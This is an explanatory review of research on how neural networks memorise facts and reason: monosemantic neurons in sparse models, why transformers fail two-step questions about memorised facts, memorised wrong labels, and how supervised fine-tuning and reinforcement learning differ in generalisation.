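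They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple coding tasks. At the same overall prediction loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones. One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
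3. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text.

The circuit still did the task when the researchers fixed everything else in the model at its average value, and the model failed when they removed only the circuit. These very specialised neurons implement a rule that works on text the model has never seen, much like the single-frequency neurons in modular addition.

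When Gao and colleagues held the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits became smaller but the model became worse at predicting code. When they instead kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the model larger, which spread those weights over more neurons, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. The loss of capability in the first case therefore seems to come mainly from having fewer nonzero weights, rather than from having simpler neurons.

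Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was still difficult in November 2026. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for a short description of when each weight matters that held up on new text. They found one for only 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, though this was more than the 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones.

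One observation fits the hypothesis better. Gao and colleagues found that, in circuits for the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. They suggest that a little sharing may be fundamentally useful to a model. The sharing may equally have arisen because their models had too few neurons, as Jermyn and colleagues' results would predict.

Researchers can create monosemantic units after training without reducing accuracy. *DUNE* (2026) describes a method that splits each polysemantic neuron into subunits with one concept each. It leaves the network's accuracy unchanged, whereas earlier methods reduced it by up to 7 percentage points. But the method only redescribes a computation that the network has already learned, so it can't show whether the network would have learned better or worse with such units.

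### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how studies measure specialisation. CIFAR-10, for example, has ten equally common categories, four of which are furry animals (cats, dogs, deer and horses). An idealised neuron in a network trained on this dataset might output 1 for a furry animal and 0 for anything else. It can be compared with a neuron that responds to every cat, and with one that responds to a single memorised photograph of a cat among 50,000 images.

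| Measure | Fur neuron | Cat neuron | Neuron for one cat photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category selectivity (Leavitt and Morcos) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of active inputs from the commonest category (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of activation from the strongest feature (Jermyn and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unusual activation (Wang and colleagues) | 1.5 | 9 | 49,999 |

The third row assumes that fur, cats and the photograph each count as a feature. The fur neuron is perfectly monosemantic by Jermyn and colleagues' measure and fairly unspecialised by the others. More importantly for the hypothesis, none of the first three measures distinguishes a neuron that recognises all cats from one that has memorised a single photograph. Wang and colleagues' score distinguishes them, but only by how rarely they respond.

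Another problem with the proxy that Yan and colleagues applied to GPT-2 and Pythia is that it counts a negative bias as a sign that many features share a neuron. In Jermyn and colleagues' networks, where the features were known, the monosemantic neurons had negative biases and the most polysemantic ones had positive biases, so the proxy would have ranked them in the wrong order. Its formula assumes that only one feature is present at a time, which is true of neither those networks nor ordinary text.

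A neuron labelled "polysemantic" (responding to unrelated concepts) because it responds to both "river bank" and "savings bank" might only detect the word "bank". In all nine language models that Ait Hou and Hwa compared, with up to 70 billion weights, two uses of the same word with different meanings shared more neural activity than two different words with the same meaning.

Other differences come from the tasks. Leavitt and Morcos used correct labels and full training sets, while Zhang and colleagues found gains mainly with wrong labels, few examples or distorted images, and almost no difference with clean labels. Those results are compatible, but the harm Leavitt and Morcos found from raising selectivity is harder to reconcile with the negligible harm Zhang and colleagues found from category-specific features. The methods may explain this difference. Directly rewarding high selectivity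 can push a network into solutions it would never otherwise reach, whereas the non-negative rule only limits the values that features can take.

None of these experiments tested long chains of reasoning. Most of the tasks need a single judgement, such as naming an object or recovering a feature. The task that comes closest to having dependent steps is finding the type of a variable in a program. Gao and colleagues partly worked out a circuit that does this in two steps. It copies the variable's name to the place that defines the variable, and later uses that name to look up the type. They did not test whether a network with more shared neurons would do this better.

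## Combining memorised facts in two-step questions

A language model can fail at a two-step question, the shortest chain of dependent reasoning, even when it has memorised both facts it needs. For example, a model may answer correctly in separate questions that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. It may still get the year wrong when asked when Barack's wife was born, unless it writes out its reasoning first. Michelle, who links the two facts, is called the bridge entity. Researchers can check separately that a model has memorised each fact, so these questions are a good test of whether stored facts get in the way of reasoning.

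### How a network can hold both facts and still fail

A transformer processes a question through a fixed series of layers. Each layer passes its results to the next, and no result returns to an earlier layer until the model has produced a word. Each layer has its own weights, so a fact stored in the third layer's weights is available only while that layer is running.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, worked out how a small eight-layer transformer correctly answers such questions. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who proposed the hypothesis about monosemantic neurons.) The network receives each name or relationship as a single symbol, so the question is "Barack", "wife", "born". It computes separate activations for each symbol, and the activations for later symbols can depend on those for earlier ones.

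| Layers | At the symbol "wife" | At the symbol "born" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Looks up Barack's wife and gets Michelle | Keeps "born" for later |
| 6 to 8 | Nothing the answer depends on | Fetches Michelle, looks up her year of birth and gets 1964 |

By contrast, the network can answer the one-step question "Michelle", "born" by looking up 1964 in the lower layers, since Michelle's name is there from the start. Training on that fact alone therefore doesn't require the network to store a copy in layers 6 to 8.

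In the two-step question, the network identifies Barack's wife as Michelle only after layer 5. By then, the layers that store Michelle's year of birth have already run, so the remaining layers can't look it up, even though the network stores both facts.

Chain of thought gets around this, because processing starts again at layer 1 once the model has written "Michelle".

### Practice at combining facts

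To find out when a network stores the second copy, Wang and colleagues invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random relationships to others, for a total of 40,000 facts. They trained the network on every fact as a one-step question, and on two-step questions that used only 95% of the facts. The facts it had practised combining were familiar, and the other 5%, which it had seen only on their own, were unfamiliar.

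The main run used 7.2 two-step training questions per familiar fact, or about 274,000 in all. The network fitted its training data in about 14,000 training steps, but up to then it had got no more than 9.2% of new combinations of familiar facts right. After roughly 50 times as much training, it got almost all of them right, much like the networks that grokked arithmetic. It scored zero on combinations of unfamiliar facts, even after 2 million training steps.

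The researchers tracked the change with two tools. The logit lens converts the activations at a middle layer into the output word they make most likely. Causal tracing replaces an activation with one from a slightly different question to see whether the answer changes. When grokking began, the logit lens already showed Michelle at layer 5, but replacing that activation had little effect on the answer, so the network was probably recalling 1964 as the memorised label for the whole question. During grokking, the answer came to depend on Michelle.

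The ratio of two-step questions to facts largely determined how long this took. At 18 questions per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Wang and colleagues explain the ratio's effect with the efficiency argument that Varma and colleagues made for arithmetic. A network that memorises every answer has to store 40,000 facts plus all the two-step answers, or about 314,000 items at a ratio of 7.2 and 724,000 at a ratio of 18. A network that combines facts needs at most two copies of each fact, or about 80,000 items, at either ratio.

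Adding more entities at a fixed ratio did not shorten the delay between the network fitting its training data and generalising. Each new person brings new facts that the network has to store whichever method it uses, whereas the general rule for arithmetic already covers a new sum.

Some questions need two facts but don't require looking up one before the other. To decide whether Barack is older than Michelle, a network can look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compare them in higher layers. On an invented task of this kind, the same sort of transformer did learn to handle unfamiliar facts. It looked up both facts in the lower layers, so it didn't need a second copy of them in the higher layers.

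### The second fact is the one that matters

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with mixed questions, in which only one of the two facts was familiar.

| "Barack's wife is Michelle" | "Michelle was born in 1964" | Accuracy on new two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | Becomes perfect |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | Improves later in training |
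| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Stays near chance |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Stays near chance |

An unfamiliar first fact causes only a delay, because the network has to learn to represent Michelle in the same way whichever fact leads to her. The researchers tested this by inserting the activation for Michelle from another fact, such as "Sasha's mother is Michelle", into the question about Barack's wife. Early in training this usually made the answer wrong. Later the network still answered correctly after the replacement, and this change came at about the same time as its accuracy on new questions rose.

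The problem lasts longer when the second fact is unfamiliar. For one-step questions, a linear formula could predict the final layer's activations almost perfectly from those at layer 5, so the upper layers were only turning the answer found by the lower layers into an output. They had not been trained to look up a result from a person and a relationship.

The researchers then trained layer 5 and above on the unfamiliar facts one at a time, feeding in internal activations in place of the usual symbols. This extra training included no two-step questions, yet accuracy rose substantially on the ones the network had been getting wrong. This is good evidence that the upper layers had lacked a usable copy of the fact, and that nothing the network had memorised was blocking the answer.

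### Facts that language models learn separately

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran a similar test on full language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Unlike the small networks, these models were trained on ordinary sentences. The researchers invented 693 chains of the same form as the Barack example, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned the models on 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-step question, with and without written reasoning. They tested the models on the other 243.

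The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, and they answered most of the new two-step questions when they could write out their reasoning. But all four did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Even the probabilities that the two open models gave to the right answers were no higher than those they gave to randomly shuffled answers.

This result is worse than the order of the layers alone would predict. Facts scattered at random across the layers would be in the right order about half the time, so the models should get about half the questions right. Balesni and colleagues tested the explanation by training the first fact in each chain into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into higher ones, but accuracy stayed at chance. Rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity at a middle layer didn't help either, because what it learned on the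 training chains didn't carry over to the test chains.

They suggest that the problem is the form of the representation. When a model learns that Barack's wife is Michelle, it learns to produce a representation that makes it output the word "Michelle". Looking up her year of birth may need a different representation, like the one the model forms when it reads her name. This is consistent with the small networks, whose upper layers had learned to do little more than convert answers into outputs.

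The models may also have failed completely because they had little practice. Each chain in the training set had two facts and one two-step question, a ratio of 0.5 questions per fact, compared with 7.2 in the main run of Wang and colleagues. The models also went through the data only once. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio may have been too low for training to favour combining facts.

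The same models did better in other conditions. When both facts in a chain appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B answered some new two-step questions without written reasoning. It may have done little reasoning to answer them, since a model trained on a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can learn to associate the two directly. Llama 3 8B also answered some questions when the facts were in the prompt.

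The most informative condition combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and correctly answered about 20% of the two-step questions. It could not have memorised those answers, so it must have combined the facts.

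Balesni and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it, but it matches the second row of the table above. The new fact always came first, and the second was always a real fact, which may have appeared in many combinations in the pretraining data. They did not test the reverse order, which should be harder if this explanation is right.

### Networks that reuse their layers

If the second fact is stored in layers that have already run, one remedy is to run them again. Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers of their network use the same weights as the lower four, so every fact was available twice. The network then learned to combine unfamiliar facts, though much more slowly than familiar ones.

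Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, passed each question through the same four layers several times. With one pass, the network never learned to combine unfamiliar facts. With two passes it learned after about 7,000 rounds of training, and with four after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as two passes, found the bridge entity for unfamiliar facts but failed at the second lookup. With extra passes, looped networks could also answer questions with more steps than any in their training data, although too many passes made the answers worse.

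He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked whether a network of this kind gains anything from the long wait. They used the same design of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, of which 2,000 were unfamiliar, with 18 two-step training questions for every familiar fact. Their network learned to combine unfamiliar facts in three stages:

1. After about 100,000 training steps, it had fitted the training data.
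2. Over the next 200,000, it began to find the right bridge entity for unfamiliar facts in its middle layers.
3. It then learned to use the bridge entity to reach the answer, and its accuracy levelled off after about 1 million steps.

They compared this network with one that had practised using the unfamiliar facts as both the first and second steps of two-step questions. If both facts in the Barack example were unfamiliar, the extra training might pair "Barack's wife is Michelle" with a familiar fact about where Michelle grew up, and pair her year of birth with the familiar fact that she is Sasha's mother. The training would still not include the question about Barack's wife's year of birth.

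The second network needed only 300,000 steps, and whenever it answered a test question correctly, the logit lens showed the bridge entity in its middle layers, as in the grokked network. The two networks also did equally well when they later had to learn new facts. He and colleagues conclude that the network establishes its method early, using familiar facts, and gradually extends it to the remaining facts during the long grokking phase. On this account, enough practice questions can replace that phase.

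A third network was trained to use the unfamiliar facts only in the second position. Its accuracy on the test questions rose late in training, just as in grokking, but the logit lens did not reveal the bridge entity in its middle layers. He and colleagues call this "fake" grokking. A late jump in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to reason through the intermediate answer. The logit lens can miss information that a network stores in an unusual form, so failing to detect the bridge entity would not prove much on its own. But the third network also did worse with new facts, which suggests that it used a different method.

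To test this, the researchers trained the networks further on 2,000 new facts, along with 8,000 old ones and the two-step questions answerable from the old facts. Suppose one new fact is that Anna's tutor is Michelle. The grokked network could often give the tutor's birth date at once. Now suppose the new fact is that Michelle's favourite composer is Bach. When asked for the favourite composer of Barack's wife, the network identified Michelle but failed to retrieve Bach. To answer such questions, it needed either another long period of training or many more practice questions about the new facts. The network with fake grokking memorised the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones.

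The order of the layers does not easily explain this failure, because the network runs the same weights again after it has found Michelle. It had probably learned to look up the composer from Michelle's name in the input rather than from its internal representation of her. Sharing weights makes the second lookup possible, but the network still has to learn to do it for each new fact.

These results apply only to transformers that share weights between layers, which most language models don't do. He and colleagues also tried only a few ways of adding practice questions, so it is unclear how often fake grokking occurs.

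### Facts memorised in fine-tuning

The failure with new facts matters in practice because companies often fine-tune language models to update the facts they can recall. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure in six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The researchers used facts from biomedical and academic databases, after checking that the models could recall no more than about 6% of them beforehand.

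After fine-tuning on 1,000 facts, the models recalled at least 97% of them but answered only 5–18% of the two-step questions correctly. Larger models did little better. The models scored between 77% and 98% on questions about what two things have in common, such as which protein carries both of two drugs. These questions are easier for a different reason from the age comparisons. The model has already memorised the same protein as the answer for each drug, so it can often answer correctly by recalling one fact.

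The researchers then looked for the missing information inside the models. Their method, self-patching, copies activations from one layer and pastes them in at another layer of the same model as it processes the same question. In the Barack example, it would copy the activations for "Barack". Self-patching adds no new information, so if it corrects the answer, the model already had the information it needed, but at the wrong layer.

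Trying every pair of layers for each question raised accuracy to between 2.2 and 6.2 times its original level. In Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy rose from 11.4% to 54.2%, but only to 18.4% when the activations pasted in came from an unrelated question. This comparison somewhat favours self-patching, because a question counted as solved if any of the model's 1,296 pairs of layers worked, while the unrelated activations were tried only once per layer, or 36 times in all.

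The most useful activations came from early and late layers, and they worked best when moved to the middle layers. This suggests that some of the information is present early on but never reaches the layers that need it in a usable form, so the problem is not only late arrival, as it was in the eight-layer network. Dai and colleagues also tracked individual questions during fine-tuning. When a model had just memorised the facts, moving activations often produced the right answer. In some cases the model later answered correctly without this help, but in others it never did, probably because a model that already recalls its training facts makes almost no errors for training to correct.

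Their remedy adds a second goal to fine-tuning, making the middle layer's representation of the first entity resemble the one at a later layer. It uses only one-step questions and doesn't change how the model runs after training. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 8.5% to 16.6% and from 9.6% to 18.7% in two Qwen models, and from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7% in two Llama models. The models still recalled about 98% of the facts. Accuracy improved in all 12 paired runs, so the gains are unlikely to be chance, but the models still got more than four in five two-step questions wrong.

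### Obstacles or unused ingredients

Language models can fail two-step questions even when the prompt contains the facts they need, which suggests that reliance on stored facts is not the only obstacle. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on at least a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The model had to give the birth year of one of the second three. No model reliably beat the one-third accuracy expected from guessing among the three years. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

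These models had only been pretrained, whereas the Llama model that Balesni and colleagues found could combine facts from its prompt had also been trained to follow instructions. But the result shows that a model can fail at two-step questions even when it has no facts to retrieve from memory, so part of the difficulty lies in carrying out two dependent steps without writing anything down.

Larger models have become better at combining memorised facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, using facts learned in pretraining. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of three-step questions right, but every model was at or near chance on four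 steps. The questions paired facts that seldom occur together, which makes memorised answers unlikely. The Gemini scores are less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer returned with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

These models have memorised far more facts than the small networks and combine them better. This is evidence against the idea that storing facts generally obstructs reasoning, although the two groups also differ in many other ways.

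Wang and colleagues give a clear example of memorised facts helping. They trained a transformer on hundreds of thousands of facts about age and similar attributes, including who was older than whom. Then they asked it to compare people whose ages were missing from the training data, which meant finding the right intermediate people among many candidates. It got 99.3% right and inferred most of the missing ages in the process. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts, did little better than guessing. Those models are now old and had no special training on the task, so the contrast is weak evidence about memory and prompts in general. But the small transformer could only have solved the problem using the facts it had memorised.

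On this evidence, networks often fail to use the stored facts they need to answer two-step questions. Models succeeded when they could write down the bridge entity, but failed with the same facts when they had to answer at once. Extra training for the upper layers, shared weights and self-patching all improved the answers without removing any facts.

Memorised answers are a more plausible obstacle. A network that has memorised the answers to its two-step training questions makes few errors on them, so further training does little to push it towards combining facts. This would slow down learning rather than block a method the network already has. None of these studies deleted memorised answers to see whether the network then combined facts sooner. They also traced facts to layers rather than individual neurons, so they can't show whether monosemantic neurons play any part in the failure.

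## Whether learning training answers by heart damages reasoning

A network that has memorised wrong answers to some of its training questions can still reason correctly about new ones. To find out why, Du and colleagues put wrong answers in the training data for two tasks with known rules, then examined what the networks computed when recalling those answers. In both tasks, recalling a wrong answer depended partly on the reasoning that leads to the right one.

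### Wrong answers built on correct reasoning

For the first task, a four-layer transformer learned from 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the matching digit of the true one, so the network could not get any of its digits by adding correctly. One example was 3012 + 2473 = 7143, where the true sum is 5485. For the second task, an eight-layer transformer learned two-step questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with 5% of the answers wrong.

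By the end of training, both networks gave nearly all the planted answers and got nearly all the unseen questions right. They learned the rule before the planted answers. By step 4,000, the addition network gave the true answer to almost every mislabelled sum, including 5485 for 3012 + 2473, although its training data gave only 7143 as the answer. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the planted answers. This is the reverse of the order in grokking, and Du and colleagues don't claim that this order always holds.

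The logit lens suggested that the network still added those 2,000 sums and then overrode the result, rather than replacing addition with recall. One layer before the end, the lens showed the first digit of the true answer for about half of the mislabelled sums, and the first digit of the planted answer for about a tenth. In the final layer, the planted digit ranked first almost every time. In the two-step network, a probe on a middle layer identified the true name more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Given the first digit of the true sum, the addition network nearly always completed the rest correctly.

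These results show that the networks computed the correct answer, but not that they needed that computation to recall the wrong one. In an example from Du and colleagues, A's mentor is B and B's mentor is C, but the training data wrongly gives D as the mentor of A's mentor. A network could store D as the answer to the whole question without working out B, the bridge entity, so B offers a way to test whether recall depends on the computation.

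The researchers used probes to find the part of the activations that identified the bridge entity, then kept removing it until a new probe could no longer identify the entity reliably. As expected, this worsened the answers to unseen questions. It also made the planted answers substantially less likely, though the effect was smaller. The network had therefore used the bridge entity as one of its cues for recalling the planted answers.

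Individual neurons in the addition network showed how it stored the exceptions. One planted answer was 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the true sum is 7564). Before memorisation, the neuron that mattered most for this error responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards it still responded to roughly the same ranges, but its activation on this one sum had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18, which removed some of the support for an answer beginning with 7. When Du and colleagues restored the activations from before memorisation, without changing any weights, the planted answers lost most of their support, and the network still got the unseen sums right.

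These neurons in Du and colleagues' network were already doing arithmetic before they helped to store an exception, so removing the ones that matter most for a memorised error would also remove part of what the network uses for addition. In Doshi and colleagues' arithmetic networks, by contrast, largely separate neurons held the rule and the wrong answers.

Each planted answer also depended on several parts of the question. The first digit of a sum depends mainly on the thousands digits, and cutting the network off from those damaged its correct answers much more than its planted ones. Cutting it off from the hundreds digits damaged the planted answers about as much as cutting it off from the thousands digits had, but damaged the correct ones only slightly. This may explain why the errors rarely spread to new sums, which might share one or two digits with a mislabelled sum but seldom the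 whole combination.

The networks were small, answered without writing out any steps, and had wrong labels on at most 10% of their training examples. Du and colleagues cite earlier work to suggest that generalisation will eventually collapse as that share rises, but they did not test this. They did find that a network could be too small to generalise well. The accuracy of the four-layer, two-step network on unseen questions fell as the share of wrong labels rose, reaching only 68% when a tenth of the labels were wrong.

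### Logic puzzles with one line changed

Most training data has correct answers, so a model that recites them looks the same as one that works them out. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) told the two apart by making small changes to logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which.

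*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different group, gives a short example. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. Oliver's statement is true when both of its parts are true or both are false.

1. Suppose Zoey is a knight. Her remark is then true, so Oliver is a knave.
2. In that case neither part of Oliver's statement holds, which makes the statement true. But a knave can't say anything true, so Zoey is not a knight.
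3. Zoey is therefore a knave and her remark is false, so Oliver is a knight. Both parts of his statement hold, and he is telling the truth, as a knight must.

If Zoey says instead that Oliver is a knight, the only consistent answer is that both are knaves. A model that had memorised the original answer would still call Oliver a knight. Xie and colleagues used such changes to define a memorisation score:

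memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. Suppose a model solves 90 out of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after the change. Its consistency is 54/90, or 0.6, and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.36.

The score measures fragility, which can have causes other than memorisation. A model that had memorised nothing but whose method worked at random half the time would solve 50 puzzles out of 100, then 25 of those 50 after the change, and so score 0.25. This is the highest score such a method can get at any success rate, so only scores well above 0.25 are clear evidence of memorisation.

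Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles with two to eight people, usually 1,000 puzzles for each number. Scores on the eight-person training puzzles reached about 0.5, which is too high to come from an unreliable method alone. Changing a puzzle's logic caused more errors than most changes to its wording. The exception was making knights lie and knaves tell the truth, which reduced accuracy almost to zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty, in which case this failure has little to do with memorised puzzles.

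The same fine-tuning made the models better at new puzzles. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally raised accuracy on puzzles with other numbers, both easier and harder. GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles before fine-tuning. After training on 10,000 of them, with answers but no reasoning steps, it solved 52% of new ones. Guessing would solve one in 256. There are about a trillion trillion possible eight-person puzzles, so the model can't have stored the answers to the new ones.

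Memorisation and generalisation therefore grew together. In an invented example, a model early in training solves 40 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 12 of those after a change. The 28 it no longer solves give it a memorisation score of 0.28. Later it solves 90 and still solves 45 of those after a change, for a score of 0.45. It has memorised more puzzles, but it also solves more puzzles robustly. Llama 3 8B followed this pattern. Its memorisation score rose, while the share of solved puzzles that it failed after a change fell.

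Even training on wrong answers helped in some cases. Xie and colleagues corrupted every training answer by switching the identity of at least one person, and Llama 3 8B still improved on new puzzles. They suggest that it learned from the identities that remained correct. But if every number of switches was equally likely, three of the five identities in a five-person answer were wrong on average, so some of the gain may have come from learning what an answer should look like. GPT-4o-mini improved when no more than half of its training answers to five-person puzzles were wrong. When all of them were wrong, it did not improve, and it got worse at easier puzzles.

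This shows that a model can memorise many of its training puzzles while it learns to reason about others. The memorisation may not have caused the improvement, because the same training produced both.

### When test accuracy hides the damage

In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for harm that an ordinary accuracy test would miss. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 maths questions with worked solutions, using a fairly high learning rate, and compared the model after three and ten passes through the data.

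| Measure | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems) | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K with a harmless sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six less similar maths tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| How well the model's loss separates training examples from unseen ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.585 | 0.722 |

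The last row is direct evidence that the model had stored more about particular examples by the tenth pass. Its accuracy on the standard test had risen slightly, but it had become more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Adding sentences that only introduced the solution, such as a proposal to work through the problem together, lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points after three passes and 4 points after ten.

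These differences are small, and they come from two stages of a single training run. The earlier version did better with each of the four added sentences, by between 1.1 and 2 points, but the four tests used the same questions, so they aren't independent results. Among the less similar tests, one accounted for nearly half of the overall gap, and the later version did better on another.

Ruan and colleagues attribute the damage to fine-tuning making correct alternative solutions less likely. A solution to a problem about three boxes of four pens could begin with 3 × 4 or with 4 + 4 + 4. Training raises the probability of whichever version is in the data and lowers the probability of the other. After many passes over the data, the alternatives have little probability left. The model can still reach the right answer by the method in its training data, but its solutions vary less, so repeated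 attempts at the same problem help less.

One of their remedies supports this explanation. It reduced the harm from repetition by giving less weight in training to tokens that the model already predicted with confidence. After ten passes, the model trained this way matched the ordinary one on GSM8K, at 76.4%, and scored 60.9% on the less similar tests, where the ordinary one scored 58.1%.

Ruan and colleagues recommend between one and four passes. Experiments with long reasoning traces, in which a model explores and checks its work over thousands of tokens, suggest that more passes work better. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fixed training at 51,200 updates and varied how many times the model trained on each example. They averaged its accuracy over two sets of competition maths problems and a set of graduate-level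 science questions.

| Passes | Different examples | Olmo 3 7B: training tokens predicted | Olmo 3 7B: test accuracy | Qwen3 4B: training tokens predicted | Qwen3 4B: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 96.1% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% | 100% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 100% | 12.4% |

Olmo's accuracy had more than doubled by the time it could predict every token of its training text correctly, and further repetition made little difference. The smaller Qwen model also improved at first, but its accuracy fell as repetition continued. Memorisation may not have caused this decline, because with a fixed number of updates, more passes over the training text also mean fewer different examples.

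Repetition also taught the models to finish their responses, which they must do to give an answer. Olmo finished only 24% of its responses within the length limit after one pass, but about 89% after 32 passes. Kopiczko and colleagues could not fully explain why repetition helps and call it an open problem.

They also trained Olmo on reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. With 400 traces repeated 16 times, it scored 40.0% on the 2024 competition problems, compared with 37.3% when trained on traces with correct answers. This suggests that the model learned more from how the traces worked through a problem than from their final answers. It doesn't show that errors are useful, because the traces with wrong answers may have come from harder problems.

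### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

These fine-tuning experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely, for instance because a program has found them correct. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that whether a model memorises depends largely on which of the two methods is used.

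The main task was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included these new values. Supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. In a navigation task, the models trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The share of correct steps fell from 80.8% to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning and rose to 91.8% with reinforcement learning.

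Xie, Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with knights-and-knaves puzzles. The memorisation score rose quickly when they fine-tuned a model on correct model-generated solutions, but hardly at all when they used reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on puzzles with three to seven people also raised their model's accuracy on eight-person puzzles from 1% to 67%.

One possible reason is that a reward carries much less information about a text than the text itself does. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found no demonstrable cases in which a model memorised the examples behind its reward signal. However, that study concerns verbatim text, which is not what the card game tests.

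Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, studied what the supervised models had memorised. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with new names for the moves, such as A, B, C and D. They also ran a fake test that asked for new names but accepted only the old ones. A model that could still solve the puzzle but ignored the new instructions would pass this test, while one that had forgotten how to solve it would fail.

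| Training of the Qwen model | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed A to D | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| Answers only, varied move names | 91% | 92% | 9% | 0% |
| Written reasoning | 100% | 73% | 28% | 3% |
| Written reasoning, varied move names | 100% | 97% | 40% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 76% | 10% | 0% |

The model trained on answers alone could still solve the puzzles, but it gave its moves using the names from training. Those names had never changed, so during training it could answer correctly without using the part of the prompt that listed them. Varying the names in the training data fixed this without any change to the training method.

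The result does not show that supervised fine-tuning is generally as good as reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues took the written reasoning from a model they had first trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, so the best supervised results also depended on reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning was also weak in places, reaching only 43% on the familiar Sokoban puzzles with a Llama model. In the card game with five cards instead of four, reinforcement learning gave the best result for Llama.

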